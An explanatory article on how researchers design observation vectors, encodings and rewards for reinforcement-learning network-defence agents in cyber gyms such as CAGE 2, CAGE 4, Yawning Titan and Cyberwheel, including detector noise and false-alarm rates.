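# Designing observations and rewards for reinforcement-learning agents in network security

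## How reinforcement learning is applied to network security

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to take actions that lead to higher scores. Researchers in universities, companies and governments have been applying the method to computer networks for several years. Some train defenders, which are programs that watch a network for signs of an intruder and choose responses, such as deleting malware from a machine or rebuilding it from a clean copy. Others train attackers, mainly to probe defences.

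Security teams already automate some responses with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known warning sign appears. A learned defender would replace these rules with a strategy found through practice. None seems to be in use yet. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. The evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because an agent learns by making mistakes and nobody can let it make thousands of them on a live network during a real break-in. Researchers therefore build a simulated network, often called a cyber gym. Before learning starts, a designer must decide which numbers the agent will receive about that network and which number it will try to maximize.

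### The loop and the return

The agent is the program that chooses actions. At each time step it receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the network. Its policy, usually a neural network, uses those numbers to choose an action. The simulator carries out the action, lets the attacker and any simulated users act, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of this loop from a fresh start until a fixed number of steps has passed or some ending condition is met.

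The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, and changing it can change the best action even when the rewards stay the same. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical defender's reward as something like −2 when a host (a machine on the network) is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for doing nothing. Suppose the penalty for restoring is raised to −3, one host is compromised, three steps remain and a restored host stays clean. Restoring at once gives rewards of −3, +0.1 and +0.1, while doing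 nothing gives −1.9 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −2.83 for restoring and −5.15 for doing nothing, so the agent should restore the host. With γ = 0.3, they are about −2.96 and −2.64, so the agent should do nothing.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the simulated network at one moment. A is the set of actions, R is the set of possible rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a defending agent, P includes the behavior of the attacker, the machines and the users. Changing the attacker therefore changes the problem the agent has to solve, even if the network stays the same.

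"Markov" refers to the assumption that once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Suppose an intruder stole the password to a file server yesterday. If the state records that the intruder has this password, it does not matter whether they got it through a fake email or a lucky guess, because they can do the same things with it now. If the state omits this fact, the assumption fails. Two networks can then have the same recorded state even though one is about to lose control of its file server, and telling them apart requires information about the past, such as yesterday's odd login.

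Defenders almost never have that entry. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, gives stolen credentials and established footholds as examples of the hidden state that breaks the Markov assumption. The appropriate model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of possible observations Ω and an observation model O(o | s, a), the probability of receiving observation o given state s and action a. The state still obeys the Markov assumption, but the agent receives only observations, which may fit many different states.

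Research in this field often uses two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than average more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

### CAGE 2

Much of the published evidence comes from one defence task, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge (CAGE 2), which runs in a simulator called CybORG. It began as a public contest held from April to July 2022, according to the *CAGE Challenge* page of TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Researchers still train agents on it, and *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses it because it is so widely adopted.

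*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which a defender protects a factory's network from an attacker. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet contains five user machines, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory cannot run without. By convention, the defender is called the blue agent, the attacker the red agent, and simulated ordinary users green agents. Red starts every episode with full control of one user machine, and blue can never evict it from there. Red then tries to move through the enterprise subnet to the operational server and disrupt it.

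For each new host, red has to discover it, scan its services, exploit one of them, and then escalate from ordinary to full ("root") access. Blue can interrupt this sequence at several points. Remove deletes an intruder that has only ordinary access. Restore also works against root access, but it interrupts the host's service and carries a penalty. Decoys are fake services that waste red's time; blue needs one step to set one up, and red usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake. Analyse inspects one host closely, Monitor sweeps the whole network, and Sleep does nothing. Remove, Restore, Analyse and the eight kinds of decoy each need a target, so 13 hosts give 143 possible actions. Monitor and Sleep bring the total to 145.

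The two scripted attackers are B-line and Meander. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without a map and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate defender against each attacker in CAGE 1, which has the same network. Each defender did much worse against the attacker it had not faced in training. Scores are total rewards, and the best possible score is zero. The defender trained on B-line averaged −10.80 against B-line and −61.05 against Meander. The one trained on Meander averaged −7.06 against Meander and −38.52 against B-line.

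A third scripted attacker, Sleep, never attacks, and almost every CAGE 2 contest entry achieved a perfect score of zero against it. With no attacker present, blue loses points only by restoring a host, so an agent that did nothing would also score zero. The result is therefore weak evidence for Kiely and colleagues' interpretation that the agents could recognise the absence of a threat.

The formal model in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024), built from CAGE 2's source code, shows most clearly how much the environment hides from the defender. Each host has an intrusion status with five values: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under root control. For the Markov assumption to hold, the state must contain the intrusion status of every host, the decoys in place, which services are running, the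 number of clients, the attacker's last action and the attacker's strategy. The strategy is needed because the B-line and Meander attackers will act differently from the same machine. The defender knows the decoys, the services and the client count, but instead of the intrusion status and the attacker's action it gets a noisy activity signal for each host, which legitimate clients also affect. The defender can use a turn on the Analyse action to learn one host's true status. Restoring a host returns its status to "scanned" rather than "unknown", so the attacker keeps what it learned. *Ask the Expert* (2026) keeps the same restriction on the defender, which never receives the attacker's internal state or plans, either during training or afterwards.

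The original CAGE 2 code also had faults in both its rewards and its observations. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that some intrusions did not appear in the defender's observation when they should have. They released a debugged version together with MiniCAGE, a lightweight rewrite that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many simulations run in parallel. To check the rewrite, they ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both simulators for 500 episodes each, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces total rewards, but it does not prove that every observation matches too.

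### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan, developed by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), does not model the operating systems, ports and named services that CAGE 2 includes. Dstl's *YAWNING TITAN* (2022) page dates its public release to 20 July 2022. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes the network as a graph whose nodes are machines and whose edges are possible connections. Each node has a vulnerability score, a flag for whether blue has isolated it, and two records of compromise, one true and one as blue sees it. An experimenter can give the agent either record, so partial observability can be switched on or off.

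Attacks reduce to one formula. With red's skill RS and a node's vulnerability v, both at most 1, an ordinary attack succeeds with a percentage probability of

$$\frac{100 \times RS^2}{RS + (1 - v)}$$

An attacker with skill 0.5 compromises a node with vulnerability 0.5 a quarter of the time, and a fully vulnerable node half the time. In each step, the attacker (red) acts, then the defender (blue) acts, and then the simulator computes the reward.

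This environment is not a realistic network, but it is useful because an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) began their experiments on it with two nodes and two blue actions and worked up to 50 nodes. CAGE 2 does not allow this kind of control because its network is fixed.

### Goal, reward and measure

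It helps to distinguish what the designer wants, what the agent maximises and what the experimenter reports. The designer's goal can be stated in ordinary language, which Hicks and colleagues do roughly as keeping a system running and useful to its users while its hosts stay uncompromised. The reward stands in for that goal by assigning numbers to outcomes, so whoever writes it must decide how many infected laptops are as bad as one rebuilt server. The measure is the number reported in the results.

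Most studies evaluate agents by their average total reward, which cannot reveal whether the reward itself is badly designed. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account, which could score well under a badly chosen reward and still be useless. Total reward also cannot show which of two rewards trains better agents. If one reward gives +1 for every step with no compromised nodes and the other gives −1 per compromised node, a total of 80 under the first cannot be meaningfully compared with a total of −35 under the second.

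Bates and colleagues read their ground truth score, the largest number of compromised nodes during or at the end of a step, directly from the simulator. Suppose red, the attacker, takes a third node and blue, the defender, then restores one of the three. A reward computed at the end of the step counts two compromised nodes, but the ground truth score is three. The score does not depend on the reward, but it does not fully capture the defender's goal. A defender that disconnected every machine could keep the score very low while leaving users with no network. Andrew and colleagues penalize blue's actions for this reason.

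### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

A policy that does well in a simulator may do badly on a real network, and practitioners call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Twenty-five specialists from academia, industry and government held an online workshop in November 2025 on how to build better cyber gyms. In the resulting paper, Hicks and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a learning task, which requires deciding what the agent observes, what it can do, how continuous activity is divided into time steps, and what earns reward.

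Observations and rewards are both part of the modelling gap, so a more faithful simulator cannot settle them. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains its defender directly in what it calls an operational network, although software generates the user activity. It still had to define what the defender observes every five seconds, which is alert counts, host availability, trap indicators and the status of honeypots (decoy machines). It also had to combine containment and disruption to users into one reward.

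Hicks and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is how the task is formulated, not the learning algorithms. This is a judgement based on experience rather than a measurement, but the CAGE 2 contest results fit it loosely. Five of the entries that relied on a single policy network used the same learning algorithm, PPO, yet their average total rewards against the B-line attacker over 100 steps ranged from about −17 to about −54. Differences in tuning and training could account for much of that spread.

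The review by McFadden and colleagues gives firmer numbers, though four of its authors also wrote the workshop paper. They found major or minor errors in how 23 of the 66 papers modelled the security problem as a decision process. In 39 papers, part of the model was missing or ambiguous, most often the state space, so readers could not work out exactly what information the agent had.

Any observation has to leave out nearly all of the network's state. A single workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of state, as Hicks and colleagues point out, but the CAGE 2 defender's observation of the whole network is only 52 bits.

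## Turning a network into a fixed-length vector

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Wang and Dechene, 2024) describes CybORG's raw output as a Python dictionary, a nested set of labelled entries covering each host's subnet, processes and system details. A neural network needs numbers, so code called a wrapper sits between the simulator and the agent and converts the dictionary into a list of numbers. Writing a wrapper takes five decisions, roughly in this order.

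1. Choose the entities that the vector will describe. Most designs use hosts, and some add subnets or the links between machines.
2. Choose the fields for each entity, such as whether someone has just scanned it or what access the attacker has to it.
3. Encode each field as one or more numbers. A yes-or-no field needs a single bit, while a field with several categories needs a code.
4. Fix the order, so that each position always refers to the same field of the same entity.
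5. Scale the values, so that a count in the thousands does not swamp a field that is only ever 0 or 1.

Designs differ even on which hosts to include. *Competitive RL for ACO*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada on autonomous cyber operations, omits two CybORG hosts from the defender's vector, the defender's own machine and the attacker's permanent foothold, because neither is contested. The standard CAGE 2 vector includes both, which adds eight bits.

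The length has to stay constant because of how an ordinary neural network starts its calculation. Its first layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where x is the observation, W is a grid of learned weights with one column per input, b is a list of learned offsets and f is a simple non-linear function. With 52 inputs and 64 units in the first layer, W has 3,328 weights. A fourteenth host would add four inputs, and W has no columns for them. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, note that a change in the size of the observation, or in the number of actions, usually means retraining the whole network. Padding and graph-based networks relax this limit.

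The order of the inputs matters for the same reason. The ninth column of W holds the weights the agent has learned for the ninth input. If that input described a server in one episode and a laptop in the next, the same weights would have to work for both. The wrapper for CAGE 4, a later and larger challenge in the series, therefore sorts its hosts and subnets before filling the vector. Its documentation page, CAGE Challenge's *BlueFlatWrapper*, describes a consistent meaning for each element as critical for learning agents.

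### The 52 bits of CAGE 2

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the CAGE 2 defender's vector as four bits for each of the 13 hosts. The first two bits record recent activity on the host (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two record the attacker's access (none, user or administrator). Foley and Highnam list a fourth access value, unknown, for the same vector in CAGE 1. With that value, the access field uses all four two-bit codes, while the activity field uses three.

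The developer guide for the corrected simulator, which Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page reproduces, gives the order of the hosts and the bit patterns. The defender's machine comes first, then the enterprise servers Ent0 to Ent2, the operational hosts OpHost0 to OpHost2, the operational server and the user machines User0 to User4. Each host has one of five patterns:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
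| 0000 | No activity detected |
| 1000 | Scan detected |
| 1011 | Exploit detected in the previous turn |
| 0011 | Exploit detected in an earlier turn |
| 0010 | Blue has used Remove on the host |

Suppose that red exploited User1 a few turns ago and has just scanned Ent1, while blue has just used Remove on User3. Ent1 is the third host in the order, so it occupies positions 9 to 12, and its bits are 1000. User1 occupies positions 37 to 40, with 0011. User3 occupies positions 45 to 48, with 0010. If everything else is quiet, the agent receives this, with spaces added between hosts:

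0000 0000 1000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0011 0000 0010 0000

The pattern for User3 means only that blue tried to remove an intruder. It does not mean that the intruder has gone.

The guide's list does not fit the description by Foley and colleagues well. The list gives a fresh exploit the same activity bits as a scan (10), although Foley and colleagues describe the two as separate values. The list also has no pattern that distinguishes user access from administrator access. At least one of the two accounts must be incomplete or wrong, so anyone interpreting a trained agent bit by bit should print the vectors that the simulator produces.

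The discrepancy also affects how many observations are possible. Three activity values and four access values make 12 meaningful combinations per host, so 13 hosts allow 12¹³, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁴, different vectors. With only five patterns per host, the number falls to 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps, enough to see at most 0.2% of even this smaller set. Many combinations will never occur in play, but the agent still has to generalise from observations it has seen to similar ones it has not.

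### What the 52 bits leave out

The simulator stores much more than four bits about each machine. Emerson and colleagues' tables list Ent1 as a Windows machine with seven open ports, running remote-login and web services among others, and the operational server as a Linux machine with one open port. The vector has no fields for either machine's operating system, ports, user accounts or processes.

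This loss is less serious because the CAGE 2 network never changes. Positions 9 to 12 always describe Ent1, so the agent can learn the fixed facts about Ent1 during training, although the resulting policy fits only this network.

Position cannot make up for facts that change during an episode, and the vector leaves out several of those:

- which decoys blue has already placed
- which service the attacker tried to exploit
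- whether blue's last action worked
- whether red is currently disrupting the operational server, the most heavily penalised event in the task
- how many steps remain
- most of what happened earlier, such as the order in which red reached the hosts

Some of these gaps clearly limit a defender's tactics. Foley and colleagues point out that a defender that knew which service an attacker favours could put its decoys there. Emerson and colleagues partly filled the gap in MiniCAGE by adding fields that track scans and decoys. But Bates and colleagues report a 52-bit observation in their MiniCAGE experiments, so a simulator's name alone does not identify the vector an agent received.

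The defender's best action can depend on how many steps remain. *Competitive RL for ACO* uses a 12-step game in which red scores 0.1 points per step for full control of a user machine and 1 point whenever blue restores a machine. Counting only those points, restoring a user machine lowers red's score when more than ten steps remain and raises it when fewer than ten remain. An agent that doesn't observe the number of remaining steps cannot tell these situations apart. The thesis therefore adds 13 bits to the defender's vector, one for each possible number of steps left from 12 to 0, and sets only the matching bit to 1. It also replaces the four bits for each host with five flags: not compromised, exploited in the last step, status unknown, at least user access for red, and full access for red.

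A clock like this suits a game that ends after 12 steps, but a working network has no final step. A defender that learned to stop restoring machines near the end of an episode would have learned a habit specific to the simulator.

### Yawning Titan and CAGE 4

According to Bates and colleagues, the vector that Yawning Titan gives the agent contains the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 where two nodes are connected and a 0 elsewhere, and each node's vulnerability and compromise status. A network of n nodes therefore needs n² + 2n entries. For example, if three fully vulnerable nodes are connected in a line and the attacker is on the first, the matrix written row by row is 010 101 010, the vulnerabilities are 111 and the compromise statuses are 100, which makes 15 entries.

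At 50 nodes the vector has 2,600 entries, and 2,500 of them are the matrix. In the simplest experiments by Bates and colleagues, only the 50 compromise statuses could change, because the nodes always formed a line, every vulnerability was 1, and blue could only scan the network or restore a node. An input that never changes adds the same amount to each unit at every step, which the offsets b can already do. With a first layer of 64 units, the 2,550 constant inputs would still add 163,200 weights to train. This does not undermine their comparison of rewards, because every agent on a given network received the same kind of vector. The matrix becomes useful when the layout varies between episodes or when blue can cut connections.

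CAGE 4 divides a larger network among five defenders, each with its own vector. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page sets out the layout position by position. The first entry is the phase of the simulated military mission, written as 0, 1 or 2. Next comes a block of 59 entries for each subnet the agent defends:

- nine entries that identify the subnet, one for each subnet in the network
- nine for the subnets whose traffic the firewall currently blocks
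- nine for the subnets that it should block under the current policy
- 16 flags for malicious processes, one per host slot
- 16 flags for malicious connections, again one per host slot

The last 32 entries hold an 8-bit message from each of the four other agents. Four of the agents defend one subnet each and receive 1 + 59 + 32 = 92 entries. The fifth defends three subnets and receives 210.

All of the bits in CAGE 2's vector encode signs of attack. In CAGE 4, more than a quarter of the 92 entries instead describe the agent's location, the current firewall setting and the setting the firewall should have. Because the vector includes both settings, an agent can learn to respond when they differ, which it could not do if it received only the current one.

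### Bits, ordinal numbers and one-hot codes

The mission phase in CAGE 4 shows why the choice of encoding matters. If the three phases are written as the ordinal numbers 0, 1 and 2, each unit in the first layer multiplies the number by a single weight, so the second phase must add exactly half of what the third adds. But when a user's work fails in Operational Zone A, the penalty is 1 point in the first phase, 10 in the second and 1 again in the third. A single weight cannot represent this rise and fall, so later layers have to learn to correct for it.

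A one-hot code avoids the problem by giving each category its own entry, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. The three phases become 100, 010 and 001, each with its own weights. Wang and Dechene convert the CAGE 4 observations this way before training. The drawback is a longer vector. Expanding only the mission phase takes the shorter CAGE 4 vector from 92 entries to 94. If the conversion also gives two entries to every yes-or-no field, as generic software for categorical inputs often does, the total rises to 185, and nearly all the added entries are redundant.

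CAGE 2's fields could be encoded in any of these ways. One ordinal number per field would need 26 entries, the two-bit codes need 52, and one-hot codes would need 91. An ordinal number only partly suits the access field, because none, user and administrator form a natural scale but "unknown" has no place on it.

Foley and colleagues trained agents with two of these encodings. One agent received 53 bits, the usual 52 plus one indicating whether its previous action had succeeded. The other received 27 decimal numbers, two for each host plus the same success signal. Over 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps against the B-line attacker, the 53-bit agent averaged −14.43 and the 27-number agent −12.95. That gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The 27-number agent was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 6.19 compared with 30.28. During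 training, the 53-bit agent was slightly more likely to have a disastrous episode, with a score below −300.

Against the Meander attacker, which neither agent had trained against, the order reversed, with the 53-bit agent scoring −145.26 and the 27-number agent −269.64. Foley and colleagues chose their best agents from training for these tests, so the scores reflect differences between two particular agents more than between the encodings. A fair test of the encodings would need many training runs with each. The results are a reason to try a compact numerical encoding, but they don't show that it is better.

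Continuous measurements, such as traffic volumes, can be given to the agent directly or first cut into bins. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) puts each continuous observation into one of three bins, then normalises the result and feeds it to a deep Q-network. The stated reason is to balance variability and memory use. Saving memory is a strong reason to bin when an agent stores a separate value for every state in a table, since even ten measurements with three bins each produce 59,049 states. It is a weaker reason for a neural network, which accepts continuous numbers directly. Binning can also hide large differences while preserving small ones. With cuts at one third and two thirds, the agent cannot distinguish suspicious-traffic ratios of 0.34 and 0.66, but it can distinguish 0.33 from 0.34.

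Scaling is less controversial. A common method subtracts each input's smallest possible value and divides by its range, so that every input lies between 0 and 1. Without scaling, a port that handled 50,000 packets adds 50,000 times its weight to a unit's sum, while an intrusion alert, encoded as 1, adds only its weight. Training can eventually compensate by making the packet count's weight tiny, but until then the count affects the unit far more than the alert does.

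Hicks and colleagues warn against including every available measurement, for two reasons. Irrelevant features that vary a lot make learning harder, presumably because they sometimes rise and fall with the reward by coincidence, and the agent needs more experience to learn that they are irrelevant. Extra features also give an attacker more to manipulate. FARLAND, an early cyber gym they describe, already included attackers that tamper with the defender's observations. However, participants in their workshop repeatedly complained about minimal bit vectors, which discard so much information that they hinder transfer to real networks and obscure what the defender is supposed to know. There is no formula for the right amount of information, but a designer can check which inputs a trained agent depends on.

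### Which inputs a trained defender uses

Foley and colleagues ran such a check on three CAGE 2 defenders: the 53-bit and 27-number agents, both trained against B-line, and a third agent trained against Meander without the success signal. They sorted the inputs into three groups: the attacker's access to hosts, the attacker's scans, and the success of the previous action. They then performed an ablation, hiding one group at a time and measuring the total reward.

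Hiding the access inputs hurt the Meander defender most, lowering its average score from about −18 to −781.23. Only repeated disruption of the operational server, which carries a penalty of 10 points per step, can produce losses on that scale. Without the scan inputs, the same agent averaged −44.70, about two and a half times its normal loss. The 53-bit agent also depended heavily on the access inputs. It usually performed adequately without the scan inputs, although its score fell as low as −812. The 27-number agent did worse when either group was hidden, especially the scan inputs. Hiding the success signal roughly doubled the average loss of the 53-bit agent, to −30.42, and tripled that of the 27-number agent, to −40.6.

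They also applied SHAP, a method based on cooperative game theory that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. It ranked access first, scans second and the success signal last for the agents that had all three. This is consistent with the ablation for the Meander defender but differs somewhat for the 27-number agent, for which scans mattered most in the ablation.

The evidence supports the claim that the agents' choices depend on the access inputs. Foley and colleagues go further and conclude that the agents are aware of the need to remove attackers from hosts. The evidence also does not show how well a defender could do without those inputs, because the study examined agents that were already trained. An agent trained without access inputs from the start might have learned to rely on scans or to restore machines on a schedule. The way an input is hidden matters too. In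 the CAGE 2 code, zeros in the access field mean that no intruder is present, so blanking those bits would give the agent false information rather than remove information.

According to the developer guide that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the original CAGE 2 code reported every Remove action as successful, even when it had failed. The corrected version appeared two years after Foley and colleagues' study. In their experiments, the success signal therefore probably could not have helped in the case they use to explain its value, where a defender fails to remove an intruder and has to change its strategy. It may have helped with other actions, and the ablation shows that the agents did use it.

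## What the defender can realistically see

A wrapper can fill the defender's observation vector from the simulator's own records, which hold the true state of every machine, or from simulated monitoring tools, which miss some attacks and flag some harmless activity. Using the records is easier to program because they already exist. A real network has no such records, so a defender trained on them may depend on inputs it won't have once deployed.

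Hicks and colleagues call these inputs "magic" observations, giving the example of a list of compromised hosts. No sensor measures compromise directly. Security tools record events such as a new process, a failed login or an odd connection, and an analyst or another program must infer from these whether an intruder is present. A designer can check each field by naming the tool that would produce it on a real network and estimating how long after the event it would arrive. The check applies only to what the agent needs once it is in use, so a reward can draw on the true state if learning stops before then.

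Reading from the simulator can also give the defender less information than a human analyst would have. For example, a real alert would often name the service under attack, but the CAGE 2 vector omits it. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) extends CybORG's basic observation by adding, for each host, stored alerts that the defender has not yet dealt with and indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an intrusion.

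Researchers disagree about how much the CAGE 2 defender sees. Oesch and colleagues write that it has perfect visibility of the attacker's actions, while *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) calls the same 52-bit observation probabilistic. The noisy activity signals in Hammar and colleagues' formal model support the second description, so "perfect visibility" seems too strong.

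### Detectors between the network and the agent

Oesch and colleagues' larger complaint about CAGE 2 does not depend on that dispute. In their view, the agent works from something close to raw logs, so it spends part of its training learning to detect intrusions, which existing products already do and probably do better. They propose giving the agent alerts from those products instead, and they describe a simulated version of this approach.

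1. The attacker acts. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the MITRE Corporation, links each technique to the kinds of data in which it leaves traces. These are its "data components".
2. The simulator looks up the data components that the action touches.
3. For each component, a detector has a set probability of noticing the action. It makes a random draw, like the flip of a weighted coin, and a single success is enough to raise an alert.
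4. The detector also has a setting for how often it raises false alarms.
5. The defender receives the alerts as its observation.

If the draws are independent, an action that touches components with detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on raises an alert with probability

$$P(\text{alert}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose a new user account has a 50% chance of raising an alert, a new process 15% and a new session 5%. An action that creates all three raises an alert about 60% of the time, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60. An attacker who avoids creating an account cuts this to about 19%, and has a better than even chance of repeating the action three times without raising an alert.

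Those three percentages come from the first of two experiments by Oesch and colleagues, who considered them realistic. They varied the detection probabilities in CybORG and found that the agent's performance changed. They conclude that an agent may fail on a real network unless the probabilities in training match the real ones. This is plausible, but they chose the "realistic" values using their own judgement, and any defender should do worse when attacks are harder to see. A direct test would train an agent under one set of probabilities and evaluate it under another, preferably one measured on a working network.

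The second experiment compared the detector-based observation with CybORG's original one on a ten-subnet network, over 100 million training steps. The article's text describes the new observation as just as effective, while a caption says it outperformed the original. But this experiment used a perfect detector, which is itself a magic observation in a more realistic format. The result shows that switching to alerts need not reduce performance when the alerts are always right, but not how well an agent handles missed attacks and false alarms.

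### Cyberwheel

The same group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US then built the design into a new cyber gym called Cyberwheel, described in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024). Each attacker action produces a "base alert", an accurate record of the source host, the target hosts, the services involved and the ATT&CK technique. This record goes to a layer of detectors modelled on commercial intrusion detection tools, which can drop it, distort it or add false alarms. The agent receives only the detectors' output. The aim is for a trained agent to read from an organisation's SIEM, the central system that collects its security alerts, rather than from the hosts themselves.

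In one example, malware on host A exploits a vulnerable service on host B. One of three detectors correctly reports malware on host A, another raises no alert, and the third wrongly reports an exploit on host C. The agent has one true alert, one false alert, and no sign that host B was attacked.

Hicks and colleagues cite Cyberwheel as an example of best practice. Researchers who have used it since have simplified the detector layer in different ways. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that raises an alert only when the attacker targets a decoy. The defender gets two yes-or-no values for each real host: whether the detector has raised an alert for it in the current step, and whether it has ever done so. The attacker causes every alert, so there are no false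 alarms. This is somewhat realistic, because ordinary users have little reason to touch a decoy. However, the detector misses any attacker who happens to avoid the decoys.

*CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses five bits per host. Three describe the defender's own network (whether the host is present, whether it is a decoy and whether it is isolated), and the other two are the same pair of alert values. The code keeps the true compromise labels and the attacker's position in a separate record for analysis, which the agent cannot see. Alerts identify the host where the activity began but not its target or the technique, because either would reveal where the attacker was going next. This may be too strict. Real network sensors commonly record both ends of a connection, so the defender may know less than an analyst would.

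*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) gives the defender the richest of the three observations. For each host, the defender sees the current alert, a record of past alerts that fades with time, the defences in place, and an inferred attack stage from 0 (no observed activity) to 6 (the attacker's final, damaging action). It also sees alert totals and trends for each subnet. The attack stage needs checking because it is realistic only if the code estimates it from alerts, as a real system could. If the code instead looks up what the attacker just did, the defender has information it could not get on a real network. Doppalapudi and colleagues describe their observations as noisy and derived from detectors, which suggests that the stage is estimated from alerts.

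These studies compare rewards, ways of representing the network, and types of controller. None set out to measure how much a defender's performance drops as its detectors get worse, which the 2024 work with a perfect detector left open.

### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

False alarms can outnumber true alerts even when a detector seems accurate, because they have so many chances to occur. In a network of 100 hosts, an episode of 100 steps has 10,000 combinations of host and step. If the attacker takes ten visible actions and the detector catches half of them, it produces five true alerts. If it also raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing is wrong, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in 21 is true.

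The general formula is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of host-steps with an attack, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is 0.001, d is 0.5 and f is 0.01, which gives 4.8%. Keeping the same attack and changing the size of the network gives these results, for the three sizes that Doppalapudi and colleagues used:

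| Hosts | Share of alerts that are true, 1% false-alarm rate | Share that are true, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 77% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1,010 | 0.5% | 4.7% |

With 100 hosts and a 1% false-alarm rate, there is roughly one false alarm per step. A defender that can take one action per step and responds to every alert would spend almost all its turns repairing healthy machines. The table also shows that the reliability of an alert depends on the network. An agent that learned to trust alerts on 15 hosts would be badly wrong on 1,010, even with an identical detector. Combining several alerts over time can help, although false alarms on real networks often come in clusters, for example when a software update triggers the same rule on many machines.

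*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders with real monitoring software. The network had 37 virtual machines and simulated staff doing routine work, and an automated attacker had two hours to reach its goals. Wazuh, a security monitoring platform, generated alerts using its default rules and several other rule sets, including 586 rules from a public collection. Defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets.

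A hand-written policy that acted on every alert effectively blocked the attacker but made much of the network unavailable. One of the reinforcement-learning agents, trained in a simulator, consistently did better on a combined measure of intrusion and disruption. Five people with experience of log analysis did better still, and they handled false alarms better than every automated defender. The group was small, but the result is more informative about false alarms than the Cyberwheel studies are, because these alerts came from real rules applied to real logs.

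A test like this needs simulated users. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, point out that without normal background activity, a defender can learn to react to anything that happens. Nyberg and colleagues also found this gap in earlier work. One study that trained defenders on virtual machines had no users apart from the attacker and did not mention false alarms.

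### Measuring the sensors

A designer can also measure detection probabilities instead of guessing them. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, did this for an industrial control network with two water tanks and three supervisory machines. They built an emulated copy, ran attacks on it and counted the packets travelling between its parts. They used these counts to estimate the POMDP's observation model. They then trained defenders in a fast simulator that used the estimated model, and tested those defenders on the emulated system.

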